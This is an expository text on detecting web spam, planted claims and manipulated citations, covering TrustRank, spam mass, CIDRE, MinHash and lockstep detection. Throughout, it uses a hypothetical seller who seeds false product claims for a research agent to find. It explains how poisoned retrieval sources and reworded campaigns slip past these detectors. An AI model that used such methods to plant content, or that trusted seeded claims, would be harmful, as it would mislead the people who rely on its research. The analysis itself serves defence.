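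TrustRank is PageRank with one change. Random jumps now lead only to the vetted sites, called seeds:

TR(i) = (1 − c) × s(i) + c × Σ TR(j)/L(j)

If there are S seeds, s(i) is 1/S for a seed and 0 for any other site. The rest of the formula works as in PageRank, with sites in place of pages. Trust shrinks by the factor c at every step, and a site with many links passes only a little trust through each one. A farm that no trusted site links to, directly or through other sites, has a score of zero however many boosting pages it contains.

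The researchers tested this on everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. To choose seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach many others. The top 25,000 included a lot of spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to attract links. They removed the sites that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They then checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable authority such as a university, a government body or a company.

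They then ranked all 31 million sites by PageRank and divided the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. They sampled 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. In the second-highest PageRank group, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained almost no spam.

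Further down the ranking, TrustRank separated the sites less well. In the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and these groups contained only 55% of the good sites. One researcher judged all the sites himself, although he had watched search company experts do the same work. The results support using TrustRank to keep spam out of the top results, but a low score is weak evidence that a site is bad.

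Tarnwell's new review site has no incoming links, so its trust score is zero. About 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links either. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem, because such sites rank low in search results anyway. But in a data void, a site with no links can be the first result because there is nothing else to show. An agent could refuse to read sites with a score of zero, but it would then miss every honest site that nobody has linked to yet.

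Sites across a whole subject can also get low trust scores. *Topical TrustRank* addresses the original TrustRank's bias towards larger communities. A site about a rare plumbing problem may score low because few of the seeds lead to that part of the web. A handful of planted pages can also do the most damage in such subjects.

### When the trusted page contains the claim

Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that their assumption had exceptions. Spammers can post links on a good message board, or build a useful page with hidden links to spam, which the researchers call a honey pot. In the researchers' seven-page example, a vetted page links to a spam page by mistake, and the spam page scores 0.13, slightly above an honest page's 0.12.

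Tarnwell's forum post is a bigger problem for TrustRank than either exception, because the claim is already on a trusted page and Tarnwell doesn't need the forum to link anywhere. If TrustRank scores the forum or thread as a whole, the fake customer's comment gets the same score as the most careful answer beside it.

The test didn't cover this case. The researchers left out 22 sites that hosted personal pages because so many people wrote on them without central control that no single label of good or bad would fit. They point out that scoring individual pages would solve the problem. That would work for personal homepages but not for a forum thread, where 50 strangers may share one page.

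### Distrust and spam mass

Distrust can spread through links too, in the opposite direction from trust. If good pages seldom link to spam, a page that does is probably spam itself. Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj of Stanford presented a method based on this idea, Anti-Trust Rank, at a 2006 workshop (*AIRWeb 2006 Program*). It starts from known spam pages and passes distrust to the pages that link to them. *Algoritma Anti TrustRank untuk Perangkingan Web Spam*, an Indonesian study of the method, recommends starting from known spam pages with a high PageRank.

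The method works well against link farms. Once someone has identified the target, all 100 boosting pages receive distrust because they link to it. Nobody can discredit a rival by linking to it from spam, because a page never receives distrust from the pages that link to it.

Forums are again the exception, because anyone can post a link to a known spam site in a thread and make the whole thread look suspicious, even though the other contributors did nothing wrong. Tarnwell's comment contains no links. If investigators had already marked Tarnwell's shop as spam, any blog that linked to it would come under suspicion. The blogs could avoid this by naming the product without linking to the shop, and an agent could still search for it.

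Spam mass measures how much of a page's rank comes from sources that nobody has vetted. It compares the page's ordinary PageRank, p, with a second score, p′, for which random jumps lead only to known good pages:

spam mass = (p − p′)/p

For a farm with no outside links, p′ is zero and the spam mass is 100%. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that the method picked out 25,000 of the 31 million AltaVista sites, and that around 95% of those 25,000 were the targets of very large farms. These figures don't measure how many farms the method missed.

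Hijacked links can hide a farm from this method. If the target with 100 boosting pages also gets the link from the popular thread, its rank rises to about 200/N, of which 153/N comes through the thread. If all the thread's rank comes from known good pages, the target's spam mass drops from 100% to 23%.

An honest new page with no incoming links gets all its PageRank from random jumps to it, so its spam mass is also 100% unless someone has already vetted it. The measure therefore makes sense only for pages with a high PageRank, where it is surprising if no reputable site contributed much. Tarnwell's pages have a low PageRank, so the measure would not distinguish them from millions of others.

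### Fake accounts with few real friends

Social networks have used a similar idea to find fake accounts. One person can create a thousand accounts and connect them to each other, but persuading real people to accept them as friends is harder. The fake accounts should therefore form a region with few connections to the rest of the network.

A network of 10,000 real accounts with 20 friends each might also contain 1,000 fake accounts that have only ten friendships with real ones. A program can assign trust to the real accounts and let it spread along friendships in steps. The real accounts' friend lists have about 200,000 entries in total, ten of which are fakes, so about 0.005% of the trust passes to the fakes at each step. After 14 steps, the fakes hold about 0.07% of the trust, and each has roughly 1/140 as much as a typical real account. The program has to stop early because the trust would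 eventually spread through the whole network.

SybilRank, a method of this kind from 2012, was tested on the Spanish social network Tuenti. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked lowest turned out to be fake, compared with about 5% of those the company inspected after user complaints. But the assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Researchers who studied the Chinese network Renren in 2011 found that most fake accounts had befriended real users and had few or no links to each other.

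Checking friendships between accounts is even less useful for forum posts, because people on forums mostly talk to strangers. An honest customer who joins to report a leaking filter may have no connections. The firm that the Fudan researchers hired posted from accounts with a history in unrelated industries, and it had no need to make those accounts befriend each other. A program that looked only at friendships could not have told them apart from occasional users.

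### Link attributes

In 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN also agreed to counter hijacked links by supporting nofollow, an attribute that a site can add to a link to tell search engines not to pass rank through it. In 2019, Google added a more specific attribute, ugc, for links in user-generated content, and another for paid links. Google now treats all three as hints, so it may still count a link that has one.

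Many forums automatically attach such an attribute to links that users post, and Wikipedia uses nofollow for links to other sites. If a search engine respects the attribute, λ in the farm calculation is zero for that link, so Tarnwell's link in the popular thread, which previously contributed as much as 333 boosting pages, would contribute nothing.

This removes one reason to spam forums, but it does little against seeding because the attribute affects only the link, not the words around it. A search engine can still index the comment, show it in a snippet and return the thread to the homeowner's agent. The agent then reads that the filter removes lead, whether or not the link beside it passes rank. The attribute can't be used on a post that has no link.

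An agent that read a page's code could use a link's ugc attribute as a clue that a visitor wrote the text nearby. But honest visitors' links carry the same attribute, and an agent usually already knows that visitors write the posts on Reddit.

### What search engines use now

Google lists PageRank as one of many ranking systems in its public guide and says it has changed a great deal since the original version. Google also uses a machine-learning system called SpamBrain, which it said in 2022 could identify both sites that buy links and sites set up to pass links on. It said it would cancel the value of those links. Google doesn't disclose enough detail for outsiders to tell how much these systems are based on methods like TrustRank or spam mass.

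Google's rules have also expanded beyond links. A 2024 policy prohibits "site reputation abuse", in which someone publishes pages on an established site to exploit its ranking. This is close to what Tarnwell does, but the policy exempts forums and comment sections. Google's separate policy against user-generated spam relies mostly on site owners to moderate what visitors post.

Google's spam detection presumably reduces how often planted pages reach agents that search through Google, without the agents having to do anything. Some pages still get through, as Guerra and colleagues found with data voids, and an attacker who edits a page that already ranks doesn't have to compete for a place in the results.

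### Authority scores for a language model

Link methods might be more useful if the links represented agreement between texts. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds such a network for reports on cyberattacks. Security companies feed these reports to language models, and an attacker could publish a false one. The reports seldom cite each other, and when they do, it may be to refute the older report, so *AuthRank* infers citations from the reports' content.

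A language model compares two documents and scores from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues or builds on the older. That score becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. To save time, the model compares only pairs whose texts a simpler program has already rated as similar. PageRank then runs on the resulting network. The final score, AuthRank, also reduces the authority of old documents and adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well. When a question comes in, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the higher-scoring half and gives the model their scores.

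Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on a standard question set to which earlier researchers had added one to five false documents per question. It improved answer accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. The data have no dates or authors, so the test covers only the basic score.

The researchers also tested five questions about hacking groups on a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten false passages per question. The model answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false passages, all with low scores, and declined to answer. In another trial, a fake security blog described a malicious web address as harmless. The model repeated this claim without AuthRank, but said it didn't know with AuthRank. The researchers consider these cases illustrative, which is fair given how few there are.

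"I don't know" is the right answer when the only source is a fake blog, but the system would give the same answer when the only source is a true first report from an unknown author. The researchers acknowledge this drawback but didn't measure how often it occurs.

Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. This assumption matters a great deal because agreement between pages can raise their rank through inferred citations, and coordinated seeding produces agreement. Suppose Tarnwell publishes five pages a week apart, each developing the one before. The model might infer a citation from each page to all the earlier ones. If the pages cite nothing else, and each divides its rank equally among the pages it cites, the oldest ends up with about four times the rank of an uncited page. The pages would then work as a small link farm, even though Tarnwell added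 no links. The gain is modest because newer documents can cite only older ones, so the pages can't form the loop that makes ordinary link farms so effective.

Mixing true and false claims could help the attacker too. Jia and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes linked honest documents with false ones because the false ones also contained correct information. They criticise an earlier system, ClaimTrust, for giving false claims high authority when they appear among many true ones. A planted buying guide that agrees with the laboratories on everything except one invented quality would likely benefit. The researchers also tried a network of individual claims, which separated true from false documents well, but they had trouble converting claim scores back into document scores.

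Another difficulty is that a research agent has no fixed collection of pages to score in advance. It could compare the pages it retrieves during a run, and STORM's average of 28 pages gives a manageable 378 pairs. But if most of those pages came from a data void, Tarnwell's could be the best connected. Scoring a large collection beforehand would avoid this, though a page edited after the scoring would keep its old authority until someone rebuilt the network.

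Scoring whole domains takes much less work. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that helps readers judge news stories and uses domain-level trust scores when it ranks background sources. This can work for a newspaper, whose editors are responsible for everything on the site, but Reddit would have one score for millions of authors. A high score would raise the agent's trust in Tarnwell's fake customer because other people had written useful posts, while a low score would lead it to discount the ten real customers whose filters leaked.

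## What citation-manipulation detection can and cannot find

Universities hire and promote scholars partly on their citation counts, and journals use their own citation counts to attract authors, so some people fake citations. Researchers have tried to detect fake citations from their number, timing and text, and from the shape of the citation network. Some of these tests don't need links between pages, so they might work on Tarnwell's campaign where link analysis fails.

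### Ways to inflate a citation count

A journal's impact factor is the number of citations it receives in one year to its papers from the previous two years, divided by the number of those papers. A journal can raise it by citing itself or by getting another journal to cite it. The second practice is called citation stacking, and a group of journals that does it is called a citation cartel. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, report that since 2007, 173 journals had been suspended from the official rankings for excessive self-citation and 55 for excessive citations between two journals.

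Editors and reviewers can also demand citations. In the survey reported in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, 14.1% of scholars said this had happened to them. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett and Rodgers, 2025) examined more than 37,000 published reviews. In 441 cases, the paper's first version didn't cite the reviewer, and the review mentioned the reviewer's own work. These reviewers approved the second version 92% of the time if it cited them and 76% of the time if it didn't. The difference doesn't prove coercion, because authors who ignored the suggestion may also have ignored good advice.

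Others upload fake papers. In *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas put six fake documents on a university website, and Google Scholar added 774 citations to their research group's papers.

### Fifty citations for $300

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested both fake papers and the market for citations. They invented a scientist who studied fake news, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name and uploaded them to three preprint servers. The papers cited each other and some papers that didn't exist. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, enough to rank 36th in the field. One server deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

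The researchers then paid $300 to a firm that sold citations. Within 40 days, the 50 citations they had ordered appeared across five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. The five papers also seemed to include citations for other customers, including an author who received the same 18 citations from each paper.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a citation network contains no record of payments, so it can't prove that someone bought a citation. But this seller saved work by using the same papers to cite several customers, which left a pattern in the network.

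Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, searched for groups of papers with identical reference lists. They found 240 such groups among 2,988 papers from five ResearchGate accounts that seemed to belong to citation sellers. One author got 224 of 436 citations from these groups. In a comparison network of almost 35,000 physics papers, the researchers found 309 groups, most of them small. The comparison is rough, because the physics data leave out references to papers outside the network, which makes lists look more alike. The ResearchGate data are also incomplete. They include only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may match only in the part that was captured.

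### Observed and expected citations

Identical reference lists are odd in any field, but two journals may cite each other often because they cover the same subject. Kojaku and colleagues designed the CIDRE algorithm to account for this.

CIDRE starts with the citations that each journal gives in one year to every other journal's papers from the previous two years. It then estimates how many citations to expect from journal i to journal j:

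expected(i, j) = out(i) × in(j) × F(i, j) / (fieldout(i) × fieldin(j))

Here out(i) is the number of citations journal i gives, and in(j) is the number journal j receives. F(i, j) is the number of citations from i's field to j's field, and the last two terms are the total citations i's field gives and j's field receives. CIDRE identifies the fields by grouping journals with similar citation patterns. The formula is CIDRE's null model, which predicts more citations between large journals and between journals in related fields.

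Suppose journal A gives 600 citations and journal B receives 500. They belong to the same field, which gives and receives 100,000 citations in total, 80,000 of them internal. The expected number of citations from A to B is

600 × 500 × 80,000 / (100,000 × 100,000) = 2.4

Chance would produce five or more citations from A to B about one time in ten, so five citations need no other explanation, but chance is not a plausible explanation for 120.

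CIDRE keeps a connection from journal A to journal B only if A cites B significantly more than expected, after correcting for the huge number of journal pairs, and more than half of those citations go to papers from the last two years. It never sets the expected number of citations below one, because the number can be close to zero between unrelated fields, and a single stray citation might then look excessive.

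CIDRE's last step is to find groups of journals. A journal's donor score is the share of its outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other journals in the group. Its recipient score is the corresponding share of its incoming citations. CIDRE begins with all journals in one group, removes those with both scores below 15%, recalculates the scores and repeats until no more journals drop out. Remaining journals connected by excessive citations form a group if they exchange at least 50 citations. In the example, A's donor score is 120/600, or 20%, and B's recipient score is 120/500, or 24%, so CIDRE reports them as a group.

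Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and found 184 groups of journals between 2010 and 2019. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups suspended from the official rankings, ten of them before the suspension. Three standard algorithms that look for densely connected communities found none of the 22. CIDRE missed some groups because the database lacked the citations, for instance those from retracted papers it had left out.

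The official rankings had not suspended the other 159 groups, and some of those clearly had innocent explanations. In one, 594 citations went to a paper about crystallography software, which two journals required users of the software to cite. In another, a literary journal's annual bibliography cited recent papers in seven other journals. A third case is harder to judge. Two surgery journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in another journal. The guideline's author was an editor at that journal and at one of the surgery journals. The guideline may well be useful, but the requirement also raised the impact factor of the journal that published it. CIDRE can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the papers.

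### When a large journal feeds a small one

CIDRE catches the pair in the example only because A is small. If A gave 4,000 citations instead of 600, its 120 citations to B would still far exceed the expected 16. But A's donor score would be only 3%, so CIDRE would remove A from the group. B would then have no excessive citations from within the group, so CIDRE would remove it too.

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, tested whether CIDRE could use open citation data to find 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate, the company behind the rankings, had named for stacking. It found none of them. This was partly because some publishers don't release their reference lists, but CIDRE also missed two pairs that the data covered well. In one of these, 83% of the citations the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* received were excessive. The donor, *Optik*,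 is so large that only 5.7% of the citations it gave were excessive ones within the group, which was below CIDRE's donor threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1% didn't help, because CIDRE then merged 3,056 journals into one group.

Mohasel Arjomandi then dropped the grouping step and looked only at recipients. This version flagged 10 of the 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking (36%), compared with 3.4% of all journals. Part of the difference came from journal size, but it flagged only 7% of similar-sized journals that Clarivate had never listed. A much simpler rule, which flags any journal that gets at least 50 citations and at least 15% of its total from one donor, caught 7 of the 28. The gap between 7 and 10 could easily be chance.

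The false-positive problem is also large. The study flagged 3.4% of 29,611 journals, or about 1,000, and only about one in 100 of those was on the list. Some of the rest may be manipulators that Clarivate missed, while others are probably harmless, such as a society's journal and its companion title.

Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, try to reduce false positives by also considering why authors cite a paper. A language model labelled about 206,000 citations by purpose, and a smaller model trained on those labels extended them to two million. The most suspicious community had 1,079 papers and 254 times as many internal citations as expected, and 64% of those citations were background or perfunctory.

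Both numbers are weaker evidence of manipulation than they appear. About 58% of all labelled citations fell into the same two categories. The null model does not account for research field, so any small speciality can score very high. A community with 0.2% of the papers and an average citation rate would score about 230 if half of its citations stayed inside it. Gupta and colleagues present the ranking as a queue for human review, which seems appropriate.

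### Spikes and convenient dates

Manipulators usually want citations that count towards a particular measure. Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, use this to look for journals that cite themselves strategically. They take the citations to a journal's papers from the last two years, calculate the share that comes from the journal itself, and divide it by the same share for papers from the five years before. If the shares are 18% and 9%, the ratio is two.

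The share of journals with a ratio above three rose from about 2% in the early 2000s to 5.6% in 2015, as editors became more interested in the impact factor. But 88% of journals had a ratio above one in 2015, because new ideas often spread first among a journal's own readers. The ratio also misses some offenders. Of the ten journals that scholars had accused of coercion most often for their size, five were in the top tenth of social science journals by this ratio and two were below the median.

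Purchased citations tend to arrive together. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for established authors whose citations had risen tenfold in one year, with that rise making up at least a quarter of their total citations. They found 1,016 such authors, 114 of whom had also received at least 18 citations from a single paper.

The c²-index is a proposed measure of how concentrated an author's citations are in papers that cite the author many times. It is the largest n for which n papers each cite the author at least n times. One author received 45 citations from each of 45 papers in the same year, which gives an index of 45. A few Nobel laureates also have an index above 40, but citations from papers that cite them this heavily make up only a small share of their totals.

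Bursts of citations can also suggest who benefits from them. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) describes a cluster of 23 authors in which those at the edge sent coordinated bursts to a few at the centre. The paper doesn't claim that the coordination was deliberate.

### Signs in the text

Paper mills, companies that sell fabricated papers, can leave traces of their methods in the wording. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, mills have probably relied on templates in which only the technical terms change. Others disguise plagiarism by replacing words with synonyms, which produces what *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* calls "tortured phrases". The title of *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) includes one, "arbitrary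 timberland", which is a garbled version of the machine-learning term "random forest".

Current language models can paraphrase without producing tortured phrases, so the absence of these phrases is now only weak evidence that a paper is genuine. AI-written papers have other flaws, such as invented references, but so do papers by honest, careless authors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *GhostCite* (2026) found that nearly 89% of papers with an invalid reference had only one. Most of these references are probably mistakes, since a citation seller would gain little from citing papers that don't exist.

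Matching reference lists may also become weaker evidence of coordination if honest authors who write with AI get their references from the same few models. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) compared small samples of computer science surveys on similar topics. Surveys from before 2022 shared less than 40% of their references, and later ones shared more than 60%.

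The same could happen with buying guides. Four sites that ask the same model for the best lead filters may publish nearly identical lists without contact with each other or with a seller.

### From citations to claims

Kojaku and colleagues suggest that CIDRE could find manipulated ratings in online shops and on social media, though they tested it only on journals. An investigator could apply a null model to planted claims by taking the network of claims and pages and checking whether pages share more claims than they would by chance.

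Suppose 1,000 pages discuss under-sink filters and four of them state the same made-up purity figure. Those four pages form six pairs that share the figure. A null model like CIDRE's, which keeps the totals fixed, can't help detect this, because moving the figure to four random pages still gives six pairs.

The test becomes useful when the same pages share a second rare claim, such as the name of an invented laboratory test. Four pages form six pairs, so if each claim had reached four of 1,000 pages independently, the expected number of pairs sharing both claims would be 6 × 6 divided by the 499,500 possible pairs. That is about 0.00007, and the investigator observes six.

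However, 1,000 pages may be the wrong comparison, for the same reason that CIDRE has to account for fields. If only 20 of the pages discuss Tarnwell's filter, only those 20 could reasonably have included either claim.

| Pages that could have stated both claims | Expected pairs sharing both | Observed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00007 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

The last row is a data void, where the only four pages about a product all repeat its maker's description, so the test has no power. The test would work better against a firm that uses the same sites for many clients, because those sites would share rare claims about several unrelated products.

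Even a very low expected number only rules out coincidence. Newspapers that print the same agency story also share several rare details.

CIDRE's trouble with large donors would also recur. A big forum might supply most of the web content about Tarnwell's filter, even if those posts are a tiny fraction of the forum's output. An investigator would therefore have to start from the product, as Mohasel Arjomandi started from the recipient. But a small honest manufacturer whose customers all use one forum would look the same. The minimum of 50 citations, which prevents false alarms from small numbers, would also exclude a campaign with four pages.

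Other measures depend on stable names. The c²-index works because an author who buys citations wants them all under one name, and because a paper's reference list shows how many times it cites that author. But on the web, a seeding firm can use a new account for every post.

Missing records also limit detection. Mohasel Arjomandi warns that an audit can't clear a journal when the reference lists of the journals that cite it are missing, and a research agent sees only the few pages it has retrieved. Automatically generated records can also far outnumber real citations. If the audit had included logs of biodiversity data downloads, they would have made up 99.8% of the citations in the 2020 impact-factor count for *Zootaxa*, a taxonomy journal. Sites that automatically republish other pages could distort counts of claims in the same way.

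It would also be hard to measure how well any of this works. CIDRE's designers could check their results against official suspensions, but there seems to be no comparable public list of seeding campaigns. Claims planted by researchers, such as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, could serve as a small substitute.

### Dating a burst of posts

A burst test checks whether a claim appears in more posts during some period than its usual rate would predict. The firm that the Fudan researchers hired delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment. Nobody had written about the invented technique before, so its usual rate was zero. Even if the investigator used CIDRE's rule and assumed one expected post, the chance of 13 or more would be about six in 100 billion.

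Anyone watching those platforms for that claim could therefore have caught this campaign easily. But the firm could have published one post a week for three months instead. That might have worked almost as well for the client, since a single article was usually enough to earn citations in the same researchers' tests.

The test also needs reliable dates. Forums and video sites usually date each post automatically, but a blog's owner can enter any date. An archived copy shows that a page existed by a certain day but not when it first appeared. If Tarnwell adds its claim to an old page, an investigator who relies on the page's original date will miss the burst.

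The impact factor's two-year window has no exact equivalent on the web, because search engines don't publish how they weigh a page's age. An investigator could still look for posts clustered just before a product launch or a busy shopping season, but honest posts also increase at those times.

### A product recall looks similar

Suppose a rival manufacturer discovers that one of its cartridges releases lead and announces a recall on a Tuesday morning. By evening, 100 sites have published the same model number and measurement in almost the same wording, though hardly anyone had mentioned that model on Monday. The co-occurrence test and the burst test would both correctly flag the pages as not independent, since they all draw on the manufacturer's announcement.

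The easiest way to recognise the recall is to look for its origin. The coverage names a company that admits to the problem, and a regulator may have published its own notice. The posts the Fudan team bought had no such origin. They appeared only because someone had paid to promote the technique.

Real events also tend to produce new information. In the days after the recall, owners might post photographs of their cartridges, a laboratory might test some, and a newspaper might correct a wrong model number. Pages written from one seller's brief are more likely to repeat the same facts in different words. This difference takes time to appear, so it helps little if an agent reads the pages on the first day. A patient seller could also prepare new details in advance.

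An investigator could also check what else the same sites publish. News sites that report this recall together will also have reported other companies' recalls together, so a group of sites that agrees only about Tarnwell's products deserves a closer look. This check is less reliable against aged accounts, like those of the Fudan team's supplier.

Tarnwell could also create a real event by launching a new filter and sending out a press release that exaggerates how much lead the filter removes. If news sites reprinted the release, the burst would have a named origin and appear on sites that cover many companies. These checks would then classify it as ordinary news, even though the claim about lead was false.

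## Detecting copied text and coordinated accounts

News sites that reprint Tarnwell's press release use almost the same words, so a program can easily detect that they share a source. Tarnwell's planted posts are harder to match because a language model can reword each one, but the accounts that publish them may still behave alike.

### Finding near-copies

To compare two texts, a program first cuts each into overlapping sequences of words. With sequences of three words, a 40-word comment has 38 of them: words 1 to 3, words 2 to 4, and so on. The program then calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences in both texts divided by the number in at least one:

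J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose someone copies the comment and changes one word in the middle. Three sequences contain that word, so the two versions share 35 sequences and each has three of its own. Their similarity is 35/41, or 0.85.

A research agent can use this method to compare every pair of pages it has read, but a search engine can't, because even a million pages form 500 billion pairs. MinHash makes the comparison faster by reducing each text to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words, and the program keeps the smallest number in each text. Every sequence in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if that sequence is in both texts. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. *Topic Discovery in Massive Text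 Corpora Based on Min-Hashing* (2018) credits this result to Andrei Broder. If the program repeats the comparison with 100 hash functions, the share of matches estimates the similarity with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

A second trick, called banding, avoids comparing most pairs at all. The program divides each text's list into b bands of r numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a language model for the energy sector, derives how often this happens. If two texts have similarity s, all r numbers in one band match with probability s^r. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The pair therefore becomes a candidate with probability

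P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 100 numbers in 20 bands of five, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches on a given band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that none of the 20 bands match is 0.67²⁰, about 0.0004, so the program finds the pair more than 99.9% of the time. For a pair with a similarity of 0.3, one band matches with probability 0.0024, and the program finds the pair 4.7% of the time.

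A last step calculates the exact similarity of each candidate pair to remove chance matches, as in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of four and treats texts as duplicates only if their exact similarity is at least 0.8. By the formula, its bands catch 99.98% of pairs at that threshold, although the paper gives 98.4%.

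### What rewording does

Changing only a few words makes a copied comment too different from the original for banding to work. The table assumes 20 bands of five and changed words at least three apart.

| Words changed out of 40 | Similarity | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 1.2% |

A language model asked to paraphrase a text will usually change far more than eight words. It could also write every version from scratch, and the texts might then share little except the product's name.

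A program that compares whole pages can miss even an exact copy. Two 1,000-word forum threads that contain the same 40-word comment share only 38 of their 1,958 three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.02. To catch the copy, an agent would have to compare the threads comment by comment, which it can't do if it has only a snippet of each.

This method is still worth including in an agent, because much of the repetition on the web is copying that nobody tries to hide, such as the news agency stories that Metales and colleagues found. But it can't be relied on to find anyone who wants to avoid detection.

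### Matching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program that compares these lists can match paraphrases and, with a multilingual model, translations. It would probably connect Tarnwell's forum post, review and blogs however they were worded.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the June war between Iran and Israel. They added campaigns written by a language model so they knew which messages were planted. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or dropped the links. Matching by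 meaning found loud campaigns, including some that spanned several languages, but missed quiet ones, which would presumably include Tarnwell's four pages.

Honest channels can also look coordinated. Half of the forwarded messages in the collection went out within about two hours of the original, and one in ten within about two minutes. On the first day of the war, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day that summer. A rule that treats fast, similar posts as suspicious would flag many people who were following the news.

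Matching texts by meaning makes this problem worse, since people who independently hold the same opinion also write texts with similar meanings. Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that this method's false positives fell unevenly across political perspectives. Embeddings can also put a claim close to its denial because both are about the same thing, so a program must also check whether two texts agree.

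The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which language models wrote the ordinary messages too. Every detector failed there because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more uniform in meaning than those on the real Telegram. Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat this as a flaw in the simulation, and part of the uniformity came from simulated channels that posted too much about the war. But detectors may also run into this problem on real platforms if honest people increasingly leave their writing to the same few models.

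### Reviewers who keep meeting

Detection based on accounts' behaviour can work without comparing the wording of their posts. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon reviewers who each gave five stars to the same three products within four days and had reviewed nothing else. Their nine reviews did not resemble each other, everyone who voted on five of them rated them helpful, and each reviewer looked genuine when viewed alone.

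The researchers searched 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 people and found 7,052 groups of at least two reviewers who had all reviewed the same three or more products. Eight employees of online shopping companies independently judged 2,431 of these groups, and their verdicts agreed closely. Groups were much easier to judge than single reviews.

The researchers' program, GSRank, scores groups on signs such as how close together the reviews appeared, how much the ratings differed from other people's and how early they came after a product's first review. It then uses the scores of groups, reviewers and products to update one another, much as PageRank does for linked pages. GSRank rates a group as more suspicious if its members also belong to other suspicious groups.

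Given one spam group and one honest group, GSRank ranked the spam group higher 93 to 95% of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers defined spam. The best competing program scored 86 to 88%, and programs that relied on the reviews' wording did poorly. GSRank's figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers had given the judges a list of warning signs, including reviews posted close together, and GSRank measures some of the same signs.

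The method also works only on groups that act together repeatedly. Mukherjee and colleagues say that a group that promotes one product once is hard to detect from its behaviour. Tarnwell could therefore escape detection by using new accounts to promote its only filter, while a seeding firm that reuses its accounts for many clients would be easier to detect.

### Accounts in lockstep

Facebook faced a similar problem with businesses that bought Likes for their pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behaviour as a group of at least n users who all Like the same m or more pages, with the group's Likes for each page falling within a period of fixed length. The period can start on a different date for each page, so the definition still covers a seller who waits between orders. A looser version also catches users who join in most but not all of the Likes.

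Facebook keeps its real thresholds secret, but the paper gives an example with 20 users, five pages and one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four pages. If the seller then used the same accounts on more pages, each additional page could get at most 19 Likes in any week. This makes a large stock of accounts much less valuable.

The researchers ran CopyCatch on billions of Likes and investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that it caught in February 2013. All 22 had produced Likes deceptively. Malicious browser extensions generated the Likes in 13 groups and fake accounts in only five, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know their browsers were producing Likes. The result is impressive, but if one group in ten were innocent, a sample of 22 would still include none about 10% of the time. The investigation also doesn't show how many groups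 CopyCatch missed. In a test on artificial data, attacks only just above the threshold were hard to find.

Sellers can try to disguise such accounts by also having them Like or follow popular things. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that this camouflage can't lower:

density of a group = total weight of the links inside it / number of accounts and targets in it

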